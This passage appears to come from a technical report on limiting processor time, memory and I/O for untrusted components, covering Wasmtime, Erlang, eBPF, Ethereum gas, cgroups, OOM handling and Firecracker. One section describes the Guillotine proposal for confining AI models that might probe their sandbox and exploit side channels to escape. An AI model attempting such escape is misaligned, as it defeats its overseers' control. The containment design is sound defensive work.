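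Wasmtime's developers are also working on a check with less overhead. At each function entry and loop head, the component reads from a particular page of memory and discards the result. To interrupt the component, the host makes that page inaccessible, so the next read causes a fault that returns control to the runtime. This slowed SpiderMonkey by only 2.8%. The check can only pause a component, so the host must decide separately whether to end it.

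### Counting function calls in Erlang

The telecommunications company Ericsson developed the Erlang language for telephone switches and designed it to run many small tasks side by side. Its runtime runs thousands of lightweight processes on a few operating-system threads. Each process may perform a fixed number of reductions per turn, 4,000 in recent versions, and a function call counts as about one reduction. When a process reaches the limit, the runtime saves its state, moves it to the back of the queue and runs the next one.

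Counting function calls is enough to meter an Erlang program because the language has no loop instruction. Code repeats when a function calls itself, so even an endless loop makes a call on every turn. A loop that makes only one call per turn would run about 4,000 times, wait for the other processes and then run another 4,000. Some built-in functions do much more work than an ordinary call, so they count as more reductions, and many of the longest-running ones can pause partway through.

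Reductions limit how long other processes wait, but not how much processor time a process can use in total. A process that loops forever gets a new allowance on every turn, and a component can get more time by starting more processes, as it can under any scheduler that gives every process an equal turn. To cap a component's total use, the host has to add up the reductions used by the component's processes and their descendants, and end those processes when the sum reaches a limit.

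### Refusing code without a known bound: the eBPF verifier

Linux lets administrators load small eBPF programs into the kernel, for example to filter network packets. An endless loop in one of these programs could freeze a processor core, so Linux checks each program before accepting it instead of metering it while it runs. The kernel's verifier steps through each possible path, tracks the values each register could hold, and rejects the program if it cannot establish that every path ends.

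Until 2019, the verifier rejected all loops. It now accepts a loop if it can trace it to the end without examining more than one million instructions. If a counter stopped the example loop after 50,000 iterations, the verifier would examine about 500,000 instructions and could accept it. If the counter stopped the loop after 200,000 iterations, the verifier would reach its limit halfway through and reject it, even though the loop would end. No method can decide for every program whether it stops, so a safe verifier has to reject some harmless programs.

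Once a program has passed the verifier, it runs without counters or clock checks, but a proof that it ends does not guarantee that it ends soon. Linux has a built-in function that repeats a piece of eBPF code up to about 8.4 million times, and the verifier does not have to step through every repetition. If a program nests one such loop inside another, the inner code can run about 70 trillion times, which would take more than 19 hours at a nanosecond each.

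| Method | What it limits | Slowdown while running | Same stopping point every time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel | Instructions, to within the code between two checks | 24–34% in pepyakin's tests, sometimes far more | Yes, if the program itself behaves the same way |
| Epochs | Elapsed time, to within about one tick | About 10–14% | No |
| Erlang reductions | Calls per turn, but not in total | No unmetered version to compare with | Roughly, but the order of the processes varies |
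| eBPF verifier | Paths through the code, before it runs | None | Same verdict on the same kernel version |

Epochs are usually the best choice for a plugin that an owner runs on one server, because it doesn't need to stop at the same instruction every time. Fuel is worth the overhead when somebody bills for the work or has to reproduce it exactly. A host can combine them, but this adds the overhead of both. In pepyakin's tests, using fuel only to count and epochs to interrupt had an overhead of 28–40%, more than ordinary fuel.

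### When prices differ from real costs

A fuel limit caps the number of units a component uses, but the owner usually cares about processor time. If operation *i* has price *pᵢ* and takes time *tᵢ*, a component with *F* units can run for at most

*F* × the largest value of *tᵢ*/*pᵢ*.

Limiting the average processor time per unit offers no protection, because a hostile component can repeat the operation that takes the most time per unit. Adding two numbers takes less than a nanosecond, while reading a number from main memory can take about a hundred. If each operation counts as one unit, a quota of a million units may allow less than a millisecond of processor time or about a tenth of a second, depending on the operation.

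Instructions that move large amounts of data are a bigger problem. Suppose one of the ten instructions in the example loop copies 1 GiB of memory and uses one unit of fuel. The loop could copy 100,000 GiB before its fuel ran out, which would take nearly three hours at 10 GiB per second. The runtime can prevent this by deducting fuel according to the amount of data. Wasmi, another WebAssembly runtime, deducts one unit per 64 bytes by default, so a single 1 GiB copy would need about 16.8 million units and exceed the limit. Wasmtime's *Struct VariableOperatorCost* lists similar settings for the amount of fuel used per byte, table element or page of memory.

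The same instructions are a problem for epochs because the runtime checks the clock only once, before a copy starts. In Wasmtime's extreme example, a component copies 128 GiB in one instruction, which would take about 13 seconds at the same speed. Limiting the component to 1 GiB of memory would reduce that to a tenth of a second.

Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs called smart contracts, has had to deal with mispriced operations in public. Many computers run each contract independently and must agree on the result, including whether the contract exceeded its limit, so Ethereum cannot limit contracts by running time. Instead, it charges a set amount of gas for each operation, and whoever requests the run pays for the gas.

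In 2016, attackers made computers across the Ethereum network fall behind by repeatedly running operations that looked up data about other accounts. These lookups could require a slow read from disk, but they were priced closer to simple arithmetic, so the attackers paid little. That October, Ethereum's developers raised the prices of several such operations, some more than tenfold. They had to raise some prices again in 2019 and 2021, partly because lookups become slower as the stored data grows. A new price can also break a contract whose author relied on the old one.

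The repricing did not solve the general problem. *Broken Metre* (Perez and Livshits, 2020) compared the gas that contracts used with the processor time and memory they needed, and found little correlation. Perez and Livshits then used an automated search to generate contracts that ran many times more slowly than typical ones for the same amount of gas. Whoever sets the gas charges can likewise search for the slowest program that runs within a given gas limit, then raise the charges for the operations it relies on.

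### Limiting memory in a shared heap

A WebAssembly component keeps most of its data in its own blocks of memory, so the runtime can easily measure and cap it. In Wasmtime, the host can limit both the size of each memory and the number of memories (Wasmtime's *store.h*). It needs both limits because ten memories of 64 MiB each add up to 640 MiB. Per-process limits on Linux are inadequate for the same reason.

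Java normally keeps every component's objects in one shared area of memory, the heap, and a garbage collector periodically frees the objects that no running code can reach. Suppose component A creates a 10 MB object and gives component B a reference to it. If the runtime counts objects against their creator's quota, B can keep the reference forever and the object will continue to use A's quota, much as an attacker could keep a victim's deleted files on a Unix disk. If the runtime instead counts objects against the quota of whoever can reach them, A can use up B's quota by giving B a small object that refers to a huge one.

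Erlang mostly avoids the problem by giving each process its own heap and copying messages between heaps. Copying takes time, so the runtime still shares large blocks of binary data, which a process's heap limit does not count by default.

JRes, which Grzegorz Czajkowski and Thorsten von Eicken developed at Cornell University in the late 1990s, counts each object's memory against the thread that created it. As a component loads, JRes rewrites its code so that each allocation also records the object's size. When the garbage collector frees the object, JRes subtracts that size from the thread's total. It also tracks each thread's processor time and network traffic. The host sets a limit for a thread or group of threads and supplies a function that JRes calls when they exceed it. That function can end the component, slow it down or raise the limit, so the host decides the policy, as the keeper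 of a meter did in KeyKOS.

JRes runs on an ordinary Java virtual machine, which makes it easy to adopt, but it can't account for work inside that machine. A component that constantly creates and discards small objects may stay within its memory limit while the garbage collector spends most of its time reclaiming them. Back, Hsieh and Lepreau (2000) pointed out in *Processes in KaffeOS* that JRes cannot charge the component for that time, or for memory the virtual machine allocates on its behalf.

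KaffeOS changes the virtual machine to give each program its own heap. It collects each heap separately, so most of the work of collection counts against the program that produced the garbage. Whenever a program stores a reference in an object, a check called a write barrier blocks the reference if it leads into another program's heap. Otherwise, one program could keep another's memory in use after the other had ended. KaffeOS can therefore reclaim a program's entire heap when the program ends, although safely ending a program that shares data takes further precautions.

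Programs that need to share objects create a shared heap, whose size is fixed once it is ready. KaffeOS counts the whole heap against the memory limit of every program that uses it. If three programs share a 12 MB heap, each is charged 12 MB, and that figure stays the same when another program leaves. If the heap were divided among them instead, each would be charged 4 MB, but when one left, the charge for the other two would rise to 6 MB, so one program's exit could push another over its limit. The drawback of KaffeOS's rule is that it counts 36 MB as in use when the real figure is 12 MB, so programs reach their limits sooner than they need to.

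Memory limits in KaffeOS form a tree, and each node's limit can be hard or soft, a choice KeyKOS did not offer. A hard limit reserves memory for the child, so the parent loses the whole amount at once. A soft limit only caps the child, and the parent loses only what the child uses. An owner can therefore reserve memory for a trusted program and cap an unverified one within the same tree.

KaffeOS ran up to 11% slower than the virtual machine on which Back and colleagues based it. The write barrier instructions took 2.26% of the running time on a database benchmark and less than 1% on the other six, so most of the slowdown probably came from indirect effects, such as poorer use of the processor's cache. IBM's commercial virtual machine ran programs several times faster than the original, and the barriers would take a larger share of the running time on a machine like that unless its compiler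 could remove the unnecessary ones.

Back and colleagues then tested isolation with a web server running small Java programs, one of which kept allocating memory without releasing any. They restarted whatever crashed. In KaffeOS, the other programs served requests at about the same speed with or without the memory hog. When all the programs shared one IBM virtual machine, they ran faster than on KaffeOS if there was no memory hog, but slower if there was one, because running out of memory damaged data that the programs shared and eventually crashed them all. Giving each program its own IBM virtual machine made the test machine, which had 256 MB of memory, unusable when there were 100 of them.

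### Time spent in host functions

A WebAssembly component has to call functions that the host provides to open a file or a network connection, and those functions are ordinary machine code without inserted checks. Suppose one of the ten instructions in the example loop calls a host function that takes 5 ms to compress some data. The call itself uses one or two units of fuel, so a million units would still allow more than 90,000 calls, which would take over seven minutes. Epochs cannot interrupt a host call, but they would stop the component after the current call returns.

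The most direct remedy is for each host function to deduct fuel for its own work. A compression function, for example, can deduct fuel according to the size of the data before it starts. The operator has to add this deduction to every host function, and the work of any function they miss goes unmetered. In *Pass a store to the call_hook*, a developer known as Stebalien (2022) described wrapping every host function in this kind of accounting code and asked Wasmtime's developers for a single place to put it, because it was too easy to miss a function.

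A host function can also spend most of its time waiting, perhaps for a network reply that never comes. Neither fuel nor epochs will end the wait, because the component isn't running. Wasmtime's *Struct Config* recommends writing the function so that it hands control back to the host while it waits. The host can then cancel the whole run after a timeout. A timeout can't interrupt a function that computes for a long time without handing back control, so the host has to divide that work into short steps or move it to another thread. Erlang programmers follow a similar rule for functions written in C, which should return within about a millisecond or run on threads set aside for long calls.

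Host functions can use up memory as well. In February 2026, Wasmtime's developers disclosed that components could exhaust the host's memory through WASI, the standard set of host functions for WebAssembly. GitLab's *CVE-2026-27204* (2026) describes how a component could make the host create an unlimited number of handles (references to things such as open files) or allocate a buffer of any size the component requested. A cap on the component's own memory did not prevent this because the allocations belonged to the host.

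Version 42.0.0 closes the gap with default limits, including one million handles per component and 128 MiB of data copied to the host per call. The developers also added limits to several older versions, but set them high so that existing programs would keep working. According to *CVE-2026-27204 Detail* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), those versions remain exposed until the operator lowers the limits.

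A limit on each call does not bound the total copied. At 128 MiB per call, the example loop could still copy about 11 TiB to the host before using up its million units, unless the host also deducts units for the copying. An operator who cannot check every host function should at least put the whole process in a cgroup. One plugin may then still starve the others in that process, but not the rest of the machine.

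## Deciding what happens when a limit is reached

When a component reaches a limit, the system can respond in several ways, from refusing one request to killing the component. In the table, a supervisor is a separate program with authority over the component, and a checkpoint is a saved state from which a stopped task can resume.

| Response | What it protects | What it costs | Resources it suits |
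|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the request | Whatever others already hold | The component has to handle an error | Process slots, disk space, new jobs |
| Slow the component | Other components' speed | Late results | Processor time, disk and network traffic |
| Freeze it | Other components' speed, and whatever is still free | No progress, and it keeps what it holds | Any resource, for a short time |
| Notify a supervisor, which may grant more | The component's work | A delay, and resources for the supervisor | Memory, occasional overruns of processor time |
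| Save a checkpoint and stop it | The work so far, and everybody else | Disk space and time to save | Memory, total processor time |
| Kill it | Everybody else | Unsaved work, and possibly shared data | Memory, process slots |

Refusing a request for resources does the least harm before the work has started. If the disk quota runs out while a plugin is overwriting its only copy of a file, the plugin loses part of the old version and cannot finish the new one. The old version stays intact if the plugin writes the new one to a temporary file and renames that file at the end.

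Slowing a component frees processor time but not memory. A job that holds 6 GiB for 10 minutes at full speed holds it for 40 minutes at a quarter of the speed. A slowed job also holds its locks for longer. A lock lets only one thread at a time change some shared data. Under the earlier cap of 50 ms per 100 ms, four busy threads pause for 87.5 ms in each period. If one of them pauses while holding a lock it needs for 1 ms, any other thread that needs the lock may wait 88.5 ms.

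To freeze a component on Linux, the supervisor writes 1 to the cgroup.freeze file. Heo notes that freezing may take some time and that the kernel updates cgroup.events when it is complete. The processes then use no processor time and cannot allocate more memory, but they keep their existing memory, locks and open connections. If swap is available, the kernel can move their data to disk, but the example plugin has no swap allowance. The supervisor can kill a frozen component, but the component cannot run its own clean-up code first. Freezing is useful while somebody inspects a component or finds more memory for it, but it is a bad choice if the component may hold a lock that others need.

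A supervisor is useful because overruns can have different causes that call for different responses. Lyons gives three examples for processor time. A background task that uses up its budget is behaving normally and can wait for the next refill. An untrusted task that exceeds its declared worst-case time has broken its contract, so the supervisor may suspend or restart it. A critical task with an optimistic budget may be handling an emergency and need more time immediately.

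The supervisor needs its own processor time and memory, or it will get stuck along with the components it supervises. The quota increases it grants also need a ceiling, because a quota that can be raised indefinitely is no quota at all. If the supervisor can add 1 GiB to the plugin's 8 GiB limit twice, the real quota is 10 GiB.

A checkpoint has to begin before the component reaches its hard limit. At the example plugin's disk limit of 100 MB per second, saving 6 GiB takes over a minute, and the component must not keep growing during the save. A program can finish much sooner if it includes custom code to save only what it needs to resume.

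Before killing a component, operators often send it a signal it can catch, and kill it only if it is still running a few seconds later. This gives a well-behaved component time to clean up. A hostile one can ignore the signal, so its other limits must stay in force during the wait.

### Why programs seldom survive a refused allocation

When a program requests memory, Linux usually gives it only a range of addresses and supplies physical memory later, when the program first uses each part of the range. By then the request has already succeeded, and an ordinary instruction that writes to memory cannot return an error. According to Heo, a normal request for a single page of memory therefore always succeeds by default, unless the kernel kills the process that needs the page.

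Some memory requests that exceed a limit return an error, but few programs recover from it. The code that handles the error may need memory itself, and developers rarely test it. WebAssembly is a partial exception, because a component must explicitly request more memory and can check whether the request succeeded. The component still needs a useful way to handle a refusal, such as shrinking a cache or rejecting a large file.

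### How Linux chooses which process to kill

If the kernel cannot reclaim enough memory, it kills the process with the highest score:

score = 1000 × (memory in use + swap in use + page tables) / allowed memory + adjustment

The allowed memory is the cgroup's limit if the cgroup has run out, or all memory and swap if the whole machine has. The adjustment ranges from −1000, which exempts a process from being killed, to +1000, according to Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_oom_score_adj(5)*. Van Riel and Rientjes explain in *linux/mm/oom_kill.c* that killing the process that uses the most memory should make another kill less likely soon afterwards. Older kernels also considered how long a process had run and how many children it had created, according to Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_oom_score(5)*.

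The score measures each process separately, so a component can use a great deal of memory without any of its processes scoring highly. Suppose the example machine has 32 GiB of memory and no swap, and the plugin has no memory limit. The trusted service is one process using 20 GiB, and the plugin has 100 processes using 110 MiB each. The service scores 625 and each plugin process about 3, so the kernel kills the service. An adjustment of +500 on the plugin's processes would not change this, but +1000 would.

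A memory limit on the plugin is safer than an OOM score adjustment because when a cgroup reaches its own limit, the kernel kills only processes in that cgroup. But it may still kill the wrong one. Suppose a plugin with an 8 GiB limit has a coordinator using 600 MiB and 75 workers using 100 MiB each. The coordinator scores 73 and each worker 12, so the kernel kills the coordinator, and the workers hold 7,500 MiB while waiting indefinitely for instructions. The memory.oom.group setting prevents this by making the kernel kill all the cgroup's processes together, except any with an adjustment of −1000. An exempt process can survive with nothing left to do, so a supervisor that restarts the plugin should run outside the plugin's cgroup.

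Killing a process may not free its memory immediately, because the process can get stuck before it exits. A separate kernel thread, the reaper, can take back most of the process's private memory. Van Riel and Rientjes have the reaper wait two seconds first, because the dying process may hold locks and the list of those locks may be in that memory. If the reaper took the list too soon, the kernel might be unable to wake the processes waiting for the locks. The reaper tries up to ten times, a tenth of a second apart, and then gives up so that the kernel can choose another victim. Memory can therefore stay exhausted for about three seconds after the first kill.

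### Using pressure to act earlier

Memory use is a poor warning sign because it includes cached files. A better sign is the time processes spend waiting for the kernel to reclaim memory, which Linux measures as part of its pressure stall information (PSI). According to the Linux kernel documentation, PSI's "some" figure is the share of time in which at least some tasks are stalled on a given resource.

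A supervisor can ask the kernel to wake it when stalls exceed a threshold. In an example from the Linux kernel documentation's *PSI*, writing "some 150000 1000000" to the memory pressure file sets a threshold of 150 ms of stalling within one second. Each cgroup has its own pressure file, so the supervisor can watch only the plugin.

This works well with memory.high, the soft limit on memory. If the plugin stalls at 6 GiB and the machine has free memory, the supervisor can raise the soft limit to 7 GiB. Otherwise it can tell the plugin to save a checkpoint, or kill it. Without a supervisor, the plugin could remain stuck at the soft limit, as containers did in the Kubernetes tests. Linux has a similar soft limit for swap, memory.swap.high. The kernel slows all further allocations once swap use exceeds this limit, which gives the supervisor time to act. Heo describes it as a point of no return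 that healthy programs should never reach.

The threshold has to balance the work lost in unnecessary kills against the risk that a machine spends all its time moving data in and out of memory (Gushchin 2026, in *mm*). Programs such as oomd and systemd-oomd use pressure to handle most cases early and leave the kernel's killer as a last resort. Gushchin objects that operators then have to deploy, update and monitor another program, which has less information than the kernel and is hard to keep running when memory is short.

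Gushchin proposes moving the policy into the kernel as small eBPF programs, partly because developers have never agreed on how best to choose a victim. When a cgroup runs out of memory, the kernel would run the handler attached to that cgroup, then those of its ancestors, until one of them freed some memory. If none did, the kernel would choose a victim as it does now. A second proposal, also titled *mm*, reclaims memory in the background before a cgroup reaches its hard limit. In its test, a program wrote a 64 MB file in a cgroup limited to 32 MB, and the cgroup no longer hit its limit. This helps with cached files, but without swap it cannot make room for a program's own data. LWN's report *Controlling memory-management with BPF*, from a kernel developers' summit in 2026, notes that no eBPF interface for memory management had yet reached the mainline kernel. Operators who want to act on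 memory pressure still need a separate supervisor.

### Stopping a component that shares data

Suppose a plugin moves 100 units between two accounts in memory that it shares with other programs. It locks the accounts, subtracts 100 from the first, and is about to add 100 to the second when the supervisor kills it. If the lock stays closed, every other program that needs the accounts waits forever. If the system opens the lock, those programs read a total that is 100 too low.

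Linux supports "robust" locks, which partly solve this. When the holder dies, the kernel wakes a waiting process and reports that the previous holder died. The new holder still has to work out what the dead process was doing and repair the data, which may be impossible if the plugin left no record.

An unverified component should therefore never change shared data directly. It should send a request to trusted code, which either completes the whole change or undoes it. A database does this with transactions. It records enough about each change to reverse it, so killing the plugin halfway through leaves both accounts as they were. The trusted code must run in a separate process or otherwise survive the kill. The database also cannot undo effects outside it, such as an email the plugin has already sent.

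### When a client's time runs out inside a shared server

Moving shared data behind a trusted server protects the data but does not prevent delays. In the drone example, the flight controller and the unverified logging component share a server, which stops if the logger's budget runs out during one of the logger's requests. The logger gets 2 ms in every 50 ms, so the controller could wait up to 48 ms for the server and miss its 20 ms deadline.

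The server could check the client's remaining time before accepting a request, but it would have to rely on a worst-case bound on its own running time, so it would reject many requests that would have finished. Another option is helping, in which the next client gives the server enough of its own time to finish the first client's request. Lyons objects that this uses one client's time to cover another's overrun. If the longest request takes 5 ms, the controller would have to set aside 5 ms for another client's request as well as the time for its own.

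Lyons instead lets a timeout handler, a separate thread with its own budget, choose a remedy. Lyons tested four remedies on a server that encrypts data. The table shows the longest time the handler took for each, starting with empty processor caches.

| Remedy | What happens to the client | Intel | Arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the client's budget | Its request continues | 4.0 µs | 8.0 µs |
| Lend the server an emergency budget | Its request finishes | 8.4 µs | 14.5 µs |
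| Suspend the client | It stops, and the server is free again | 13.4 µs | 23.2 µs |
| Roll the server back | It learns how far the server got and can continue later | 14.6 µs | 25.2 µs |

Rollback works here because the server encrypts data in blocks of 16 bytes and keeps two copies of its state. It works on one copy, and when it finishes a block, it switches the two in a single step that nothing can interrupt. The other copy is therefore always consistent. When time runs out, the handler:

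1. reads from the consistent copy how much the server has finished;
2. sends that figure to the client, which also returns the client's scheduling context;
3. resets the server to a saved starting point;
4. lends the server enough time to get ready for the next request, then takes that time back.

Once its budget refills, the client can ask the server to continue from where it stopped. The client makes progress as long as its budget covers at least one batch of data. If the server could only start over, a client with too small a budget would never finish.

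Lyons then had two clients request 4 MiB of encryption at a time, with budgets that together used the whole processor. When neither had enough time to finish its request, the handler kept rolling the server back, and each client's throughput stayed almost proportional to its budget. The server had very little state to restore, so rollback would take longer in a server with large data structures. The handler must also be as trustworthy as the server, because it can change the server's memory and registers.

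For the logger, rollback is the best choice if the server's work divides into small steps. Otherwise, the handler can undo the request and return an error. An emergency budget makes more sense for the flight controller because its request has to finish. Extending the logger's budget every time would be the fastest fix, but it would remove the limit that protects the controller.

### Choosing a response for each component

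The right response depends mostly on what a sudden stop would destroy. A stateless function, such as one that resizes an image, keeps nothing between calls, so the system can kill it and let the caller try again. Killing a control loop is unsafe because the machine it controls keeps moving after the software stops.

| Component | When processor time runs out | When memory runs out | What the owner must prepare |
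|---|---|---|---|
| Stateless function | Kill it and return an error | Kill it and return an error | A separate sandbox for each call, and a caller that can handle the error |
| Database plugin | Slow it between transactions; if one overruns, undo it and release its locks | Undo the transaction, then kill all the plugin's processes | A separate process for the plugin, with all changes made through the database |
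| Control loop | If verified, give it an emergency budget and suspend less critical work; if not, switch to a verified fallback | Prevent this by allocating all its memory before the machine starts moving | Enough spare time for the emergency budget or the fallback |
| Long computation | Slow it, or save a checkpoint and stop it if its total quota is used up | Save a checkpoint when pressure rises, then stop it and resume with more memory | Regular checkpoints, and disk space for them |

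## Choosing an isolation boundary and testing the limits

A supervisor can kill a plugin cleanly if the plugin has its own process, but not if it shares one with the database it extends. The isolation boundary, the layer that separates a component from everything else, therefore affects what the system can do when the component reaches a limit. It also determines which resources the system can count.

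The table lists five common boundaries, from the weakest separation to the strongest.

| Boundary | What the component shares | Memory cap | Input and output cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language runtime | The host's process, its kernel and the hardware | A setting in the runtime | Accounting code in each host function |
| Container | The host's kernel and the hardware | memory.max | io.max for disks, separate tools for the network |
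| User-space kernel (gVisor) | The same, but with far fewer direct calls to the host's kernel | memory.max on the whole sandbox | As for a container |
| Small virtual machine (Firecracker) | The hardware and the host software that runs the machine | The machine's fixed size | A rate limiter on each virtual device |
| Separate machine | The network and whatever is at the other end of it | The memory installed | The speed of its devices, and limits set by the services it calls |

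A language runtime has the lowest overhead. Once it has compiled the code, it can usually start a component in well under a millisecond, and the component needs little memory beyond its own data. In *Firecracker*, Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020) ruled out this option for AWS Lambda, Amazon's service for running customers' functions, because customers may upload any Linux program and a language runtime can run only the kind of code it was built for.

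A container can run any Linux program and usually starts in a fraction of a second. It needs little extra memory because it shares the host's kernel. The component makes system calls, or requests for services, directly to that kernel, and a bug in how the kernel handles any of these calls might let the component escape. The owner can block the calls that a component does not need, but this may break software. According to Agache and colleagues, a trivial Linux program uses 15 different system calls, while a typical Ubuntu installation needs 224.

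At the other extreme, a separate machine shares no processor or memory with the trusted service. A physical server can take minutes to start and needs memory for a complete operating system, and other workloads cannot use its idle capacity. A faulty component can still flood the service with requests over the network, so the service needs a request limit for each client.

### A second kernel in user space

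gVisor puts another kernel, called the Sentry, between the component and the host's kernel. The Sentry is an ordinary program that intercepts the component's system calls and responds to them itself. Each sandbox has its own Sentry, and each container in the sandbox has a second helper, the Gofer, which provides access to files (gVisor). Starting a sandbox therefore means starting these helpers as well as the component.

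The Sentry uses most of the extra memory, and the amount depends on the workload. According to gVisor's *Production guide*, programs that mainly compute should slow down little or not at all, but databases and other programs that constantly use disks or the network are likely to perform worse. Such a slowdown can also distort measurements of AI agents that work in a sandbox.

The container's cgroup limits cover the Sentry as well as the component, but the memory readings are easy to misinterpret. gVisor's *Resource Model* explains that the Sentry keeps the component's data in a memfd, a file held in memory, so "anon" in memory.stat covers only the Sentry. If memory.stat showed 100 MiB of "anon" and 5 GiB of "file", nearly all of the 5 GiB would be the component's data. An owner who didn't check the "shmem" figure might wrongly conclude that the kernel could reclaim most of it.

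### Small virtual machines

A virtual machine runs the component on its own complete kernel, called the guest kernel. A fork bomb inside the virtual machine fills the guest kernel's process table, not the host's. The processor's virtualisation features prevent the guest from accessing the host's memory, and a program on the host, the virtual machine monitor, emulates the disks and network cards that the guest uses.

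Virtual machines typically take seconds to start, which is too slow for a function that may run for a tenth of a second. Lambda originally gave each customer a virtual machine and ran each of that customer's functions in a separate container inside it. Agache and colleagues built Firecracker so that every function could have its own small virtual machine. Firecracker emulates only a few devices and has about 50,000 lines of code, compared with more than 1.4 million for QEMU, a general-purpose virtual machine monitor.

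Firecracker starts running the customer's code in less than 125 ms if the guest uses a stripped-down kernel. The standard Ubuntu kernel took another 900 ms, partly because it searched for devices that Firecracker does not provide. Even 125 ms is a noticeable delay, so Lambda keeps some virtual machines ready. The average number it needs is the creation rate multiplied by the time each machine takes to start, so a server that creates 80 per second at 125 ms each needs 10 in reserve.

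Firecracker's monitor uses about 3 MB of memory per virtual machine, and QEMU's uses about 131 MB. A server with 1 TB of memory has room for about 8,000 functions of 128 MB each. Running each function in its own virtual machine would take an additional 24 GB with Firecracker and more than 1 TB with QEMU. The guest kernel also needs memory, which comes out of the function's 128 MB.

The main weakness these 2020 measurements exposed was slow disk reads. The test server's disk could handle over 340,000 small reads per second, but a Firecracker guest managed only about 13,000 because the monitor processed them one at a time. Agache and colleagues expected to fix this.

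The host sets each machine's memory size and number of virtual cores, and can also put the Firecracker process in a cgroup to limit its processor time. Lambda grants up to ten times as much processor time and memory as its servers have, which Agache and colleagues call "a statistical bet" that the functions will not all be busy at once. The bet is safest when the functions belong to unrelated customers. A single customer with thousands of functions could make them all busy together, so the provider also needs to limit each customer's total.

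### Firecracker's token buckets

Firecracker limits each virtual disk and network device with a token bucket. Every byte that the guest transfers uses up one token. The bucket refills at a constant rate *r* but never holds more than its capacity *B*, and the guest has to wait when it is empty. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a textbook chapter, points out that a sender with a full bucket can send a burst equal to the bucket's capacity. In any *t* seconds, the guest can therefore transfer at most

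*B* + *r* · *t*.

A second bucket limits operations, as io.max also does.

The operator chooses the bucket's size and refill time, and can add a one-time burst to speed up booting. Refilling starts only after the guest has used up that burst, according to *Interface TokenBucket* in the documentation for firecracker-node, a Firecracker client.

Suppose the bucket holds 20 MB and refills in 200 ms, which gives a rate of 100 MB per second. The one-time burst is 50 MB, and the disk can write 1,000 MB per second. The guest writes 200 MB as soon as it starts:

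1. The first 50 MB use the one-time burst and take 50 ms at the disk's full speed.
2. The bucket supplies 20 MB of the remaining 150 MB immediately.
3. The other 130 MB have to wait for new tokens, so steps 2 and 3 together take 130/100 = 1.3 seconds.

The whole write takes 1.35 seconds. If the guest later writes another 200 MB, starting with a full bucket, that write takes (200 − 20)/100 = 1.8 seconds because the one-time burst never refills.

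The guest averages close to 100 MB per second, but it can write 40 MB in a single 200 ms period by using 20 MB of tokens from the full bucket and 20 MB of new ones. The drone's radio driver could burst in the same way when it was able to run two budgets back to back. A full bucket also lets the guest use the disk at full speed for about 22 ms, which may delay the trusted service's reads.

A 2 MB bucket that refills in 20 ms would shorten this burst to about 2 ms at the same nominal rate, but it could slow the guest far more than the operator intended. Cloud Hypervisor, another virtual machine monitor, uses a limiter based on Firecracker's. Its *I/O Throttling* document warns that the limiter stops the device for a fixed 100 ms whenever the bucket is empty. The small bucket would be full after 20 ms and gain nothing in the other 80 ms, so the guest would get about 2 MB every 100 ms, or 20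 MB per second instead of 100. The larger bucket would refill throughout the pause and gain 10 MB. *I/O Throttling* therefore recommends a refill time longer than 100 ms.

Firecracker applies the limits in the monitor because the operator cannot trust a guest to limit itself. Each request takes processor time in the monitor and the host's kernel, so a cap on requests limits that work too. The limits apply to each device separately, so a guest with three disks can write three times as much as a guest with one. Cloud Hypervisor lets several disks share one limit.

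### Guillotine: separate hardware for an AI model

A virtual machine and its hypervisor normally take turns running on the same processor cores. Each leaves traces in the core's caches and other internal memory, so the virtual machine may be able to infer what the hypervisor did by timing its own work. This is a side channel, an unintended way for information to leak.

*GUILLOTINE* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes closing such channels, for AI models that might study their sandbox to find a way out, by running the model and the hypervisor on separate processor cores. Each set of cores has its own caches, main memory and connections to that memory. The hypervisor cores can read and change the model's memory, but the model cores have no physical connection to the hypervisor's memory.

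This separation also prevents the model from starving the hypervisor of processor time or memory. A hypervisor core can pause a model core, inspect it, run it one instruction at a time or switch it off. In an ordinary virtual machine system, the hypervisor must first regain control of the core, usually through a timer interrupt.

Guillotine's model cores cannot use disks, networks or graphics processors directly. To make a request, the model writes it to a small region of shared memory and interrupts a hypervisor core, which checks the request and carries it out. This channel needs a quota even though the processors are separate, because a flood of interrupts could keep the hypervisor core too busy for anything else. Guillotine's hardware therefore limits the interrupt rate.

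Guillotine also has physical controls, which range from cutting the model off from all its devices, to disconnecting the power and network cables, to destroying the equipment. At least five of seven administrators must agree to relax the restrictions, but three can tighten them. If the hypervisor cores and the administrators' console stop receiving regular signals from each other, the machine shuts down.

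Mickens and colleagues proposed Guillotine without reporting a prototype or measurements. It would need new processors, and the overhead of checking every request to a graphics processor, where models do most of their computation, is unknown. An owner could not lend idle hypervisor cores to the model, because that would undo the separation. Mickens and colleagues accept that Guillotine would make models more expensive to run, and want regulators to require it for the most dangerous models.

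The design makes most sense if one assumes that a model can find and exploit a subtle side channel. If the only concern is that a plugin might loop forever, separate cores on an ordinary machine give much of the same protection against starvation at far lower cost.

### Work and tables that nobody's quota covers

A service can slow down or its host can run out of memory even when the owner has set every limit correctly. One reason is that the kernel does work for a component without counting it against the component's limits. Banga and colleagues tackled this problem with resource containers in the 1990s, and Linux cgroups have not fully solved it. *Making Memory Account Accountable*, by Yang, Shen and colleagues, cites research from 2019 in which work done for containers by kernel threads, system services and interrupts did not count against the containers' limits.

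The kernel also keeps tables and counters that all containers share. The process table has its own cgroup limit, but many of the other tables and counters do not. If one of them fills up, requests from every container can fail, even if each container has memory left. A virtual machine reduces this risk because most of the tables its programs use belong to the guest kernel.

When Linux kernel code allocates memory for its own records, the kernel charges a cgroup only if that code requests it, usually by setting a flag. The kernel has thousands of places that allocate or free memory, and if a developer forgets the flag in one of them, that memory goes uncharged. seL4 avoids this kind of mistake because a component has to supply the memory for any kernel object it creates.

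In 2022, Yang and colleagues searched version 5.10 of the Linux kernel for such gaps. Their tool analysed the kernel's code without running it:

1. It started from the counters that record each cgroup's memory use and traced backwards to find every function that changes them.
2. It followed each piece of allocated memory through the code to see whether one of those functions charged for it.
3. It checked whether the allocating code had set the flag.
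4. It discarded any gap that no system call could reach.

This took about three minutes and left 242 suspected bugs. Yang and colleagues then ran 1,469 existing kernel tests, other tools and a few tests of their own to see which of the suspect allocations they could trigger. They confirmed that programs could reach 162. Most of the other 80 lay deep in the code, where the tests might not have reached, so some may be real as well.

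Flags affecting 19 allocations were removed to check that the tool was not missing obvious cases. It found all 19, but that is a small sample. The tool can also miss a function that charges for memory on one code path but not another.

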